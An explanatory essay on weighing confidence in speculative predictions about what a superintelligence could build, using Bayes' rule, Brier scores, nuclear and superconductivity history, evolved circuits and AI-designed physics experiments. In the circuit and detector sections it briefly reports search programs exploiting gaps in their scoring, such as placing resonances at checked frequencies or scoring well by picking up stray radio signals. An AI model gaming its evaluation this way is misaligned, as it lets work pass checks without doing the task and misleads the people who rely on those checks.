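# How to judge confidence in speculative long-run predictions about advanced AI

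## The predictions at issue and the terms for judging them

Speculative long-run predictions about advanced AI are claims about what machines far more capable than people would build or discover. Some extend a few decades ahead, but many have no date. They range from the fairly mild (scientific research would speed up) to the very strange (a machine might find a way to travel faster than light). No experiment can currently settle them, because the machines they describe do not exist.

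These predictions matter outside philosophy because some people base policy on predictions like them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They argue that a machine of this kind would kill everyone, and they want an international treaty to shut down the research that could lead to one. In a large online supplement, they set out what they think such a machine could do. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He judged its central thesis unproven and thought it equally premature for sceptics to declare victory. His complaint is mostly about confidence. A prediction may turn out true even if nobody had good grounds for being sure of it, but we can examine those grounds now.

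The machine in question is a *superintelligence*, which would exceed "every human at almost every mental task", as Kraus quotes the book. This definition is relative to human ability and does not imply unlimited power, as the people who take the idea most seriously acknowledge. *Human-level is not the limit*, from AISafety.info, an educational site run by specialists and volunteers, describes a system that would hugely outperform humans in science and strategy but could not solve every problem. The same site's *How powerful would a superintelligence become?* says that a superintelligence would face physical limits on computation, know nothing of remote parts of the universe, and be unable to quickly solve the hardest cases of certain search problems. The last limit rests on a conjecture that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*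 adds that some systems are chaotic, so atomic-scale uncertainty grows until it makes forecasts useless, however clever the forecaster. The dispute is over how far limits like these lie above human ability, and how much of that gap a machine would cover.

### Three predictions, from mild to bold

The mildest prediction, the acceleration claim, is that AI would do what humanity could have done anyway, only sooner. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that many important technologies "would likely take humanity decades, centuries, or millennia to figure out", and that a superintelligence "would be able to" work them out quickly. They hedge the human timetable with "likely" but state the superintelligence's ability without a hedge.

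Yudkowsky and Soares support this partly with arithmetic about speed, given in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, also from the supplement. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If it takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike, a transistor switching a billion times a second can do the work of a million spikes a second, which is 10,000 times the neuron's rate. They mean this as a lower bound on one aspect of what physics allows, not as an estimate of what it takes to simulate a neuron, and it seems reasonable enough as a lower bound.

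The transistor arithmetic puts a bound on thinking, but research also needs experiments, and here they word their claim more cautiously. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could master engineering at the molecular scale, because they see the task as mostly a matter of thought and do not expect the testing to take very long. Kraus grants that good simulation and better use of existing data could bring very large speed-ups, but he doubts that inventing microscopic self-replicating factories would be easy, especially for a machine only moderately smarter than people. The arithmetic cannot be used to settle this disagreement because it does not include how long laboratory work takes.

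A bolder prediction, the limits claim, is that AI would push technology close to the limits set by physics. The last part of the book's story includes machines that draw hydrogen out of stars for fuel and computers that run on a star's whole output. In the supplement's *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the exact technologies are "all speculative, in a sense", but consider it "an easier call" that a superintelligence "would run close to the physical limits". They are therefore more confident in the general claim than in any of its examples, which is reasonable in some fields but needs an argument here.

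The modal verb changes from page to page. When they discuss minds instead of technologies, Yudkowsky and Soares write that machines "could get near those limits", and their next sentence is about what the laws of physics permit, so "could" here is a claim about physics. "Would run close" is a forecast of what a certain kind of machine will do if somebody builds one. A reader can accept the first claim and still doubt the second. AISafety.info is more guarded than either, saying only that human technology so far "probably isn't close to the limit", which leaves open how far anyone will get.

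The limits claim also has no date. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves caution that a technology being achievable in principle does not show that early smarter-than-human systems could build it. "Close" is also vague unless we specify which quantity is close to which limit. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, from the research organisation Forethought, tries to do this for the efficiency with which an AI system learns. It estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Before GPT-6 existed, it extrapolated from earlier models that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If one machine operation is worth about as much as one brain operation, the machine is 100,000 times less efficient than a person. The brain is not at the physical limit either. The estimate is rough, as Forethought acknowledges, but it shows what a checkable version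 of the claim would look like.

Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a treaty does not depend on any of this. They write that how near the limits a superintelligence could get "doesn't actually matter" to their argument, since they think humanity would lose to a much weaker one.

The boldest prediction is the new-physics claim, which concerns the physical limits themselves. According to AISafety.info's *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible*, a superintelligence that discovered a discrepancy between physics as we think it works and physics as it really works "might be able to do things we currently believe to be impossible". The article gives faster-than-light travel or communication as an example and Newton's theory of gravity as a precedent. Extensive observations supported Newton's theory until some cases were found that did not fit, and Einstein's relativity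 replaced it.

The sentence has two hedges. It applies only if the machine finds a discrepancy, which requires that one exist, and even then the machine only "might" be able to exploit it. The general argument behind it is an induction from history. *Strong uncontainability*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, points out that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth, though both consisted of the same biological species, and challenges the idea that ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on the AI safety wiki Arbital, gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who is shown a sketch of an air conditioner and does not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they don't know the facts that make it work. Another Arbital entry, *Advanced agent properties*, concludes only that where we do not know all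 the rules, we may not be able to readily put a low upper bound on what an AI could achieve. That is far from a reason to expect an AI to achieve a great deal.

The standard reply is that we know some domains rather well. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reply to energy, arguing that the physics of producing it is so constrained and well understood that whatever a superintelligence builds there will probably be something humans had at least considered. This is also a prediction, hedged with "I suspect", and for energy engineering it is nearly the opposite of the new-physics claim.

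The claims are ordered from mild to bold by how much would have to be true for each to hold, but a bolder claim does not necessarily imply a milder one. A machine could stumble on one new physical effect and still work far from the limits in most of its engineering. The word "limits" is also ambiguous. If physics differs from what we think, the real limits differ from the ones we calculate, and a machine that got close to the real ones might do things that today's theories forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares's examples (stars, toxins, quantum computers) all stay within known physics, so the fairest reading of the limits claim is that it refers to known limits.

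The verbs tend to get softer as the content gets bolder, from "would be able to" down to "might", which makes the claims hard to compare. Someone who says a machine might break a supposed law of nature could be less likely to be wrong than someone who says it would speed up chemistry, because "might" commits them to so little. Comparing the claims requires separating what a sentence describes from how probable its author thinks that is.

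### Credence and Bayes' rule

A *credence* is the probability that a person assigns to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It depends on the person and their evidence, so two careful people can have different credences in the same claim. None of the wordings above specifies a credence. "Probably" suggests one above 0.5, and "might" is compatible with almost any credence above 0.

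Bayes' rule tells a person how to change a credence when evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing that evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

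Suppose someone gives the limits claim a credence of 0.1, so her odds are 1 to 9. Then an AI system designs a working artificial ribosome (the part of a cell that assembles proteins) and a laboratory builds it. She thinks this had a probability of 0.4 if the limits claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, a ratio of 4. Her new odds are 4 to 9, and her new credence is 4/13, or about 0.31. The numbers are invented, but in general someone who starts with a low credence can see quite striking evidence and still find the claim rather unlikely. Three findings of that strength would take her from 0.1 to about 0.88, but only if each had a ratio of 4 even given the others, which would not be true of three ribosomes from the same laboratory.

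The real disagreements are about the ratio. If she would have expected the ribosome just as much had the limits claim been false, her ratio is 1 and the news, however impressive, should not change her confidence. In many arguments about AI, one person reports a remarkable result, another is unimpressed, and neither says how probable the result was on the other's view.

### Calibration and the Brier score

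Bayes' rule keeps a person's credences consistent with one another, but only outcomes can show whether the initial credences were sensible. A forecaster has good *calibration* if events she gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise at other levels. A forecaster can feel sure without being well calibrated. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), observed that many people he talked to had very confident opinions about where AI was heading, and that they would have been equally confident five years earlier.

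Skill also requires more than calibration. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. The *Brier score* rewards both calibration and telling wet days from dry ones. For a single forecast, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 for rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a useful benchmark.

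The error is squared so that a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by announcing her real credence. If her credence is p and she announces q, her expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Rounding 0.8 up to 0.99 to sound decisive adds 0.036 to her expected score and gives her a score of 0.98 if she turns out to be wrong.

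### Why a claim about 2100 gives no feedback

One probability from this debate shows the difficulty. Kraus recounts that Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. (This prediction of catastrophe goes beyond the three claims about technology.) If Roose dies of something else, the forecast scores 0.99, nearly the worst possible score. If AI does kill him, the forecast scores 0.000025, but there may be nobody alive to calculate it.

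Predictions about technology in 2100 are not much easier to score, because the Brier formula needs an outcome and, in 2026, that outcome is 74 years away. A weather forecaster gets results the next day and can use them to correct overconfidence, but most people now making claims about 2100 will be dead before the outcome is known. A single result would also reveal little about calibration, because a well-calibrated person who says 0.9 is wrong one time in ten. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, and forecasts about what a superintelligence would build provide few independent tests because most of them depend on the same few assumptions.

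The wording makes the claims even harder to judge. All three are conditional on somebody building a superintelligence, so they can't be scored if nobody does. The limits claim has no deadline, so disappointing results by 2100 would not refute it, because its defenders could reply that the machines need more time. The new-physics claim is worded with "might", so no outcome could contradict it.

Evidence can still change someone's mind before 2100, as it did for the woman with the ribosome. But the ratio of 4 she used was her own estimate of how much more probable the result would be in one kind of world than in another. She lives in only one of those worlds, and she has no record of similar past estimates to show how well she makes them.

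## What "physics not yet understood" can mean

The new-physics claim depends on a gap between how the world works and how people think it works, which can be of several kinds. *Unknown fundamental physics* means particles, forces or laws that are missing from established theories. *Unworked consequences* are effects that known laws imply but nobody has yet derived or observed. *Unmodelled effects* are effects that science understands well enough but a particular designer left out of a model, often because including all known physics would make design impossible.

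An unmodelled effect and a new force can look the same to an onlooker, who sees that a device works but can't see why. But it would be much less surprising for a machine to find another unmodelled effect than a new force. Nuclear energy, probably the most popular historical example of experts underestimating what physics allows, is a mixed case.

### Nuclear energy

By the early 1930s physicists knew that atomic nuclei held a great deal of energy. A helium atom weighs about 0.7 per cent less than four hydrogen atoms, and by Einstein's E = mc² the missing mass corresponds to the energy that hydrogen would release by turning into helium. Nobody knew how to get energy out of nuclei at a useful rate.

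In 1932 James Chadwick, working in Cambridge, identified the neutron, a particle with about the mass of a proton and no electric charge. Until then it was unknown fundamental physics, and the usual picture of the nucleus had only protons and electrons, although Ernest Rutherford, who ran the laboratory, had suggested a neutral particle in 1920. In September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method his colleagues had used, which was to split lithium nuclei with fast protons. Each split released many times the energy of the proton that caused it, but nuclei repel protons and almost all the protons missed, so the apparatus used far more energy than it produced.

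Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and, by his own later account, soon thought of a way round the problem. A nucleus does not repel a neutron, so if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could sustain itself. If each splitting causes k more on average, one splitting leads to kⁿ splittings after n rounds. Over a thousand rounds, the reaction grows about 21,000 times if k is 1.01 but practically stops if k is 0.99. Szilard's idea needed no physics beyond the neutron, but he did not know whether a suitable element existed.

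Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934 and must have been splitting nuclei without recognising it. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid, in which electric repulsion nearly cancels the surface tension, so that a small disturbance can break the drop in two. That model was already some years old, so fission was mostly a consequence of existing physics that nobody had worked out. It doesn't fit that category perfectly, because in 1938 there was no established theory of the force that holds nuclei together. In 1939 teams in Paris and New York measured how many neutrons each fission released and found more than two on average, which no theory of the time could have predicted.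 Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942. This required no new physical law, but it did take very pure graphite, tons of uranium and a lot of measurement.

The neutron, the only new particle the reactor depended on, had therefore been discovered more than a year before Rutherford made his remark. He was wrong about the future of nuclear power because he had not realized what neutrons could do and nobody had yet noticed fission.

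Nielsen (2023) recounts a second famous misjudgement in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the US armed forces, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off, and he spoke "as an expert in explosives". Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy. Nielsen seems right that pushing two inert lumps of material together looks like an absurd way to destroy a city until one understands a good deal of physics. But the people building the bomb did understand that physics. Leahy's model of explosives left it out, so his mistake is closer to an unmodelled effect.

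The neutron's history shows that one new particle can lead to a major technology within about ten years. But it is a single case, and people remember it because it worked. Neutrons were also unusually easy to obtain, because every atom heavier than ordinary hydrogen contains them and Chadwick could knock them loose with a radioactive source on a bench.

### High-temperature superconductivity

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The effect was discovered in mercury in 1911. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how it works in ordinary metals: vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, which move without losing energy. By 1973 the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted was 23 kelvin (−250 °C), and many specialists doubted that this mechanism could work much above 30.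 In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at around 35 kelvin in a copper-oxide ceramic, a surprising material because ceramics usually conduct poorly. The next year a related compound superconducted at about 93 kelvin, a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen can reach.

The ceramic contains electrons and nuclei that attract and repel each other by ordinary electric forces. Physicists have known how to write the equations for such systems since the 1920s, but the equations are hard to solve. In a much simplified model, each site in the crystal can be empty, hold one electron in either of two spin states, or hold two electrons with opposite spins. That gives 4ᴺ combinations for N sites. Forty sites give about 10²⁴, and a visible speck of ceramic has vastly more sites. So the effect could follow from known laws and still go unpredicted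 for decades.

Physicists infer that known laws allow these ceramics to superconduct. They still disagree about what pairs the electrons, so nobody can claim to have derived the effect from the equations. They make the inference because the ingredients are ordinary, the known laws work very well at the energies involved, and nothing in the ceramics' behaviour seems to require a new particle or force.

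This case gives more support than the nuclear one to the view that intelligence is the main bottleneck in science. A machine much better than people at approximating such equations would have plenty to find even if no laws were left to discover. But Bednorz and Müller found their ceramic by making and measuring samples, and we can't tell from this case how much of that work better thinking could have replaced.

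### A chip and an accidental radio

Unmodelled effects are much easier to find. Adrian Thompson's 1996 paper, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, describes a circuit that a program designed by trial and error on a real chip. The chip had small logic cells that software could rewire, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of it. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and output 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. This would be trivial with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought it could not be done. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones vary.

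The program began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a way to wire the hundred cells. It loaded each string onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. The best string went into the next generation unchanged, and the program made the other 49 by recombining and mutating strings, with high scorers more likely to become parents. By about generation 4,100 the circuit worked without visible fault. The whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

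The score took no account of how a circuit worked. Thompson found that only 32 cells mattered in the winning circuit. Some of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when he fixed them at a constant value. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. An engineer who lays out a digital chip treats each cell as a logic gate that is either on or off, and ignores what the transistors do in between. This simplification makes the design tractable for a human. The program searched without it, so it could settle on circuits that relied on the in-between behaviour.

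Such a circuit can depend on conditions that nobody specified. Thompson's circuit worked over the roughly 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but it began to make small errors when he warmed it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and it took another hundred generations to restore perfect performance. Other people were more surprised by all this than Thompson, who had set up the experiment so that the physical behaviour of the silicon could come into play but did not know in advance which behaviour it would be.

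Jon Bird and Paul Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, from ten transistors. Transistors wired at random hardly ever oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded output amplitude, even if the output was noise, to give the search somewhere to start. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. These signals happened to stay steady for the two milliseconds over which the equipment took its samples.

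The genuine oscillators also behaved oddly. One stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. The circuits did not oscillate in simulations that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected.

These results should not change a person's credence in unknown fundamental physics that a superintelligence could use. Radio waves and electromagnetic coupling were textbook physics long before 1996, and circuits would pick them up whether or not there are undiscovered forces, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is about 1.

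One reply is that the program had no information about which effects were in the textbooks, so it would have used an unknown force as readily as a known one. That is true if the unknown force is strong enough to shift a voltage on a laboratory bench, but the dispute is about whether any such force exists. Thompson never established exactly how his unconnected cells affected the circuit, but he had several ordinary candidate explanations, so the result is weak evidence for a new law. The experiments support a more modest claim, that a search which tests its designs on real hardware will find solutions that nobody thought to model.

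Bird and Layzell add that a simulation could hardly have produced their radio, because the experimenter decides in advance which parts of the environment a simulated circuit can respond to. This limitation matters for judging what AI has done in physics so far, since much of the design work was done in simulators.

### What AI has contributed to physics

Gravitational-wave detectors measure tiny distortions of space by comparing laser light sent along two long arms. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for new layouts by starting from a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with hundreds of adjustable settings. At extreme settings a component effectively disappears, so a program can change the layout by adjusting the settings. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, they had 50 designs that, in simulation,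 beat Voyager, a planned upgrade of the American LIGO detectors, even after they had tuned Voyager's settings for the same task. For the aftermath of neutron-star collisions, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it should detect about 69 times as many events.

The designs come from a simulator of known optics, so at most they are consequences of known physics that nobody had worked out, and some of that work may already have been done. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, from July 2025, reports that the team spent months making sense of one design. They concluded that it probably relied on theoretical ideas for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had pursued experimentally. Adhikari estimated that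 these insights would have made LIGO itself 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive all along, which is a large gain in this field but far less than a factor of four.

Unmodelled effects mostly made the machine's designs worse. The main comparison had left out thermal noise. When Krenn and colleagues calculated it for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with short cavities, so they had to optimise again with a longer minimum path. They also had to score designs at 100 frequencies, because with fewer the program would place narrow resonances at the frequencies being checked. This is much like Layzell's problem with his radio, except that here the program exploited a gap in the scoring rather than a physical effect.

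Nobody has built these detectors, but another of Krenn's programs found a simpler way to entangle two particles of light that have never interacted. According to Quanta Magazine, a team in China built that experiment in December 2024 and it worked. This design too is a consequence of existing theory that nobody had worked out, in this case quantum mechanics. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues, 2026) is further from new physics in any sense. It uses machine learning to choose the lengths, orientations and internal settings of a network of fictional detectors, to demonstrate how to plan real ones.

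The boldest wording describes a result about dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with specks of dust in it. Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025) quotes one of the physicists saying they had shown that AI could discover new physics. The work later won a prize from the journal that published it, according to Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026). The finding is interesting, but it is not a new force of nature.

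For *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2023), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues filmed 9 to 18 plastic particles moving in a plasma and trained three small neural networks on their paths. One network learned the forces between particles, another the forces from the surroundings and the third the drag. Together they accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the particles' acceleration. Because the networks could fit the acceleration well and still get the individual forces wrong, the team also estimated each particle's mass in two ways, from the drag and from the forces between particles. The two estimates agreed.

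With some of these forces, one particle can attract another that repels it. This only appears to break Newton's rule that two bodies push on each other equally, because ions streaming past a particle leave a wake that also acts on its neighbours. Physicists had expected this effect, and the networks provided a precise description of it. The departures from standard theory were less expected. The usual theory says that a particle's charge is proportional to mᵖ, where m is its mass and p = 1/3. Yu and colleagues found values of p between 0.30 and 0.80, rising with gas pressure. They could not explain the discrepancy. Collisions in the gas would be the obvious explanation, but they should push p below 1/3.

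This discrepancy is probably a consequence of known laws that nobody has worked out yet, though it could in principle point to anything. Known laws will probably explain it because the particles interact through ions, electrons and electric fields, and the standard theory ignores collisions and other complications. The result also took a lot of human work. According to Emory University, the physicists met weekly for more than a year to find the right structure for the networks.

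The results closest to fundamental physics are the least novel. Quanta Magazine describes how the computer scientist Rose Yu and her colleagues trained models on data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and recovered the symmetries behind Einstein's special relativity without building them in. Because these symmetries were already known, the result was useful mainly as a test of the method. Another group obtained a formula for how densely dark matter clumps that fits the data better than the human-made one. The formula does not reveal what dark matter is, and one of the physicists complained that it came without an explanation of how to arrive at it.

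In the same month that Emory announced new physics, Quanta Magazine wrote that AI had "not yet led to new discoveries in physics". Both can be right if Emory meant consequences of known laws that nobody had worked out and Quanta meant something more fundamental. None of the results above is a case of unknown fundamental physics.

### The argument for exploitation

The argument that a superintelligence would exploit physics nobody yet understands needs four premises:

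1. Physics is incomplete.
2. The missing part has effects that somebody could produce with obtainable means.
3. An AI could find those effects.
4. The effects would yield a technology that matters.

Few physicists would deny that physics is incomplete. No established theory fully combines gravity with quantum mechanics, and no known particle accounts for dark matter. The argument goes wrong if "the missing part" changes meaning partway through. Someone might cite dark matter to show that physics is incomplete, then cite Thompson's chip to show that a search can find strange effects on a laboratory bench. Both points are true, but the chip did not use dark matter, so they don't show whether a machine could.

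If "physics not yet understood" means unmodelled effects, the first three premises are easy to accept, because every engineering model leaves something out and a simple program from the 1990s could find some of it. The doubt is whether the results matter, given how easily circuits that rely on such effects fail when conditions change. If it means consequences of known physics that nobody has worked out, copper-oxide ceramics are a good reason to think that useful effects remain and that people can produce them. The disagreement is then mostly about how far a machine could get without laboratory experiments. Whether there are any effects within reach is seriously in doubt only if the phrase means unknown fundamental physics.

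Someone can take the dangers of superintelligence very seriously without assuming new fundamental laws of physics. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) assumes that a superintelligence would still be subject to physics, and worries that it might quickly discover dangerous technologies that would have taken people centuries to find. His examples include engineered viruses and easily made nuclear weapons, neither of which would require a new law.

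In his earlier notes, Nielsen also answers the objection that anything easy and dramatic would already have happened by chance. Water molecules, for instance, have so many possible arrangements that billions of years of random mixing have tried only a tiny fraction of them, whereas someone who understands water can aim for the interesting ones. This is a good reply for consequences not yet worked out, where the ingredients are known and the difficulty is choosing among arrangements. It helps much less with an unknown force, because we lack the understanding needed to direct the search.

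All four premises have to be true, so the conclusion cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. The last one is easy to overlook because people who tell the story of the neutron already know how it ended. Neutrinos are nearly massless particles that pass through almost everything. Reactors have produced them in enormous numbers since 1942, and physicists first detected them in 1956. They were new to physics, and we can both produce and detect them, but seventy years later no important technology depends on them.

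## How much room established physics leaves for usable discoveries

The neutrino has no important use, and the physicist Sean Carroll argues that any particle still undiscovered would be just as little use. If he is right, nobody could produce the effects of unknown fundamental physics with obtainable means, and the boldest version of the argument for exploitation fails. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), he maintains that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life, including biology, chemistry and technology. ("Supervenes" means that nothing can change in the everyday world unless something changes in the underlying fields.) His claim covers a range of conditions that excludes black holes and the Big Bang, and he does not think physics is nearly finished.

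### Carroll's argument

Carroll calls these laws the Core Theory. It combines the Standard Model, which covers every known particle and every known force except gravity, with Einstein's general relativity, which covers gravity. Physicists have no full theory of quantum gravity, but as *Gravitons and Pions* (2019) explains, they have a quantum version of general relativity that works at ordinary energies. The Core Theory is a quantum field theory, in which particles are vibrations of fields that fill all of space. More precisely, it is an *effective field theory*, which includes only the fields that matter below some energy.

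Fermi's theory of radioactive decay, from the 1930s, is an older example. It treats four particles as meeting at a point, when in reality a heavy particle called the W passes between them. *Cosmological Probes of Light Relics* (2018) notes that the theory still describes the weak interactions of neutrinos well at energies far below the W's mass. The error is roughly (E/M)², where E is the energy of the process and M is the energy equivalent of the W's mass, both in electronvolts (eV). A chemical reaction releases a few eV per molecule, a radioactive decay releases about a million, and M is 8 × 10¹⁰. For a typical decay, leaving out the W causes an error of less than two parts in ten billion. Physicists can also calculate where Fermi's theory must fail, because its collision probabilities grow with energy and pass 100 per cent at several hundred billion eV. They found the W in 1983, below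 that energy.

Carroll applies the same reasoning to whatever the Core Theory leaves out. Experimenters have tested the theory up to about 10¹¹ eV, while he puts everyday processes below about 10⁹ eV, roughly the energy in a proton's mass. If a missing particle has a mass of 10¹¹ eV or more, then by the formula it changes a chemical reaction at 1 eV by at most about one part in 10²². Particles this heavy therefore make practically no difference to chemistry, however many there are.

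For light particles he also relies on a rule called crossing symmetry. If an unknown particle X can bounce off an electron, then an electron and its antimatter counterpart, the positron, can collide and turn into an X and an anti-X, and the theory ties the two probabilities together. An X that interacted strongly enough with ordinary matter to be useful would therefore also be easy to create. In the 1990s a collider near Geneva called LEP smashed electrons into positrons and made about 17 million Z particles. A Z can decay into any particle that is affected by the weak force and has less than half the Z's mass, so each additional kind would shorten the Z's lifetime. From the measured decays, physicists calculated the number of kinds of light neutrino as 2.98, give or take 0.01. We know of three, which leaves no room for a fourth or for any other light particle with an ordinary weak charge.

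Any particle physicists have not yet found should be too heavy to make, too short-lived to use, or too weakly interacting to affect matter. Colliders already make plenty of particles that interact strongly but decay almost at once, and nobody can do much with them. According to Carroll, the last new particle that anyone put to practical use was the pion, discovered in 1947. A charged pion lasts 26 billionths of a second, just long enough for doctors to have tried pion beams against tumours. The neutron was much more useful because it interacts strongly with nuclei and survives for about a quarter of an hour on its own. It was still undiscovered in 1931, but a similar particle could hardly escape notice with today's experiments.

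In 1890, classical physics already could not explain the colours of light that hot gases emit, or how much heat it takes to warm a gas. A physicist at the time might still have felt as sure of the laws of everyday life as physicists do now, and would have missed the transistor and the laser, which depend on quantum mechanics. Today, nobody knows of a comparable failure of established physics to explain ordinary matter. *Fingerprinting New Physics with Effective Field Theories* (2025) lists gravity, neutrino masses and the scarcity of antimatter among the things the Standard Model does not account for. Experimenters can study neutrino masses on Earth, but only with enormous detectors.

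The switch from Newton to Einstein, which AISafety.info gave as a precedent for new physics, is also less encouraging than it looks, because relativity left Newton's theory almost exactly right wherever people had tested it. Engineers who design navigation satellites have to correct for relativity, but only by 38 millionths of a second a day. *In Pursuit of New Paradigms* (2024), a set of lectures for young physicists, generalises this by treating almost every paradigm shift in fundamental physics as the discovery of a new effective field theory. On that view, the old theory can remain accurate after a revolution wherever it had already passed its tests.

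### How strong a new force could be

A light particle that couples weakly to matter would produce a force, and physicists usually compare such forces with gravity. They write the potential energy of two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r as

V(r) = −(Gm₁m₂/r)(1 + α e^(−r/λ))

where G is Newton's gravitational constant, α is the strength of the new force relative to gravity and λ is its range. A heavier particle gives a shorter range. A mass of 1 eV corresponds to about 0.2 micrometres.

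*Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026) collects the current limits. At ranges of a few centimetres, any new force of this kind has less than a ten-thousandth of the strength of gravity (α < 10⁻⁴). A long-range force that depended on something other than mass would make different materials fall at different rates. The MICROSCOPE satellite compared how titanium and platinum fell in orbit between 2016 and 2018, and *Result of the MICROSCOPE Weak Equivalence Principle test* (2022) reports no difference at the level of 2.7 parts in 10¹⁵.

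Much less is known about short distances. According to *Optomechanical vector sensing of new forces at 6 micron separation* (2024), nobody has directly measured gravity between surfaces less than 52 micrometres apart, and the limits on new forces weaken by orders of magnitude below 10 micrometres. Stars provide better limits. In *Leading bounds on micro- to picometer fifth forces from neutron star cooling* (2025), Fiorillo, Lella and colleagues studied five neutron stars (the very dense remnants of exploded stars), each several hundred thousand years old. If a suitable light particle existed, collisions inside the stars would create it, and it would carry heat away. They simulated the cooling for various masses and compositions, compared the results with the stars' measured ages and brightness, and found no sign of extra heat loss. This limits α to at most about 4 × 10¹⁰ for forces with ranges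 between about a picometre and a micrometre.

Even at forty billion times the strength of gravity, the new force would be some 10²⁵ times weaker than the electric force, because the electric repulsion between two protons is about 10³⁶ times their gravitational attraction. Electric forces mostly cancel in bulk matter, though, and the new force would not. With a range of 0.2 micrometres and the full permitted strength, it would make two nearly touching thick gold plates attract each other with a pressure of about 0.00025 pascals, or one 400-millionth of atmospheric pressure. Fiorillo and colleagues think that uncertainties in nuclear physics could shift their limit on the particle's coupling by a factor of two or three. The force depends on the square of the coupling, so the pressure might be nearly ten times greater. A sensitive instrument could measure that, but it is hard to see any other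 use for it.

The limits on dark matter are similarly discouraging for an engineer. Physicists look for dark-matter particles with tanks of liquid deep underground, where a nucleus would recoil if a particle hit it. *Dark Matter Search with the DEAP-3600 Detector* (2026) covers 790.8 days of data from a tank containing 3,269 kg of argon. It finds that, for a particle of 10¹¹ eV, each proton or neutron presents a target area of at most 3.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ square centimetres. The LZ detector, which uses xenon, sets tighter limits. *Return of the CHAMPs* (2026) puts them between 10⁻⁴⁸ and 10⁻⁴⁶ square centimetres for masses from about 10¹⁰ eV to several times 10¹² eV. Even if the target area were 10⁻⁴⁶ square centimetres, a particle would on average travel more than a billion kilometres through solid lead before it hit a nucleus.

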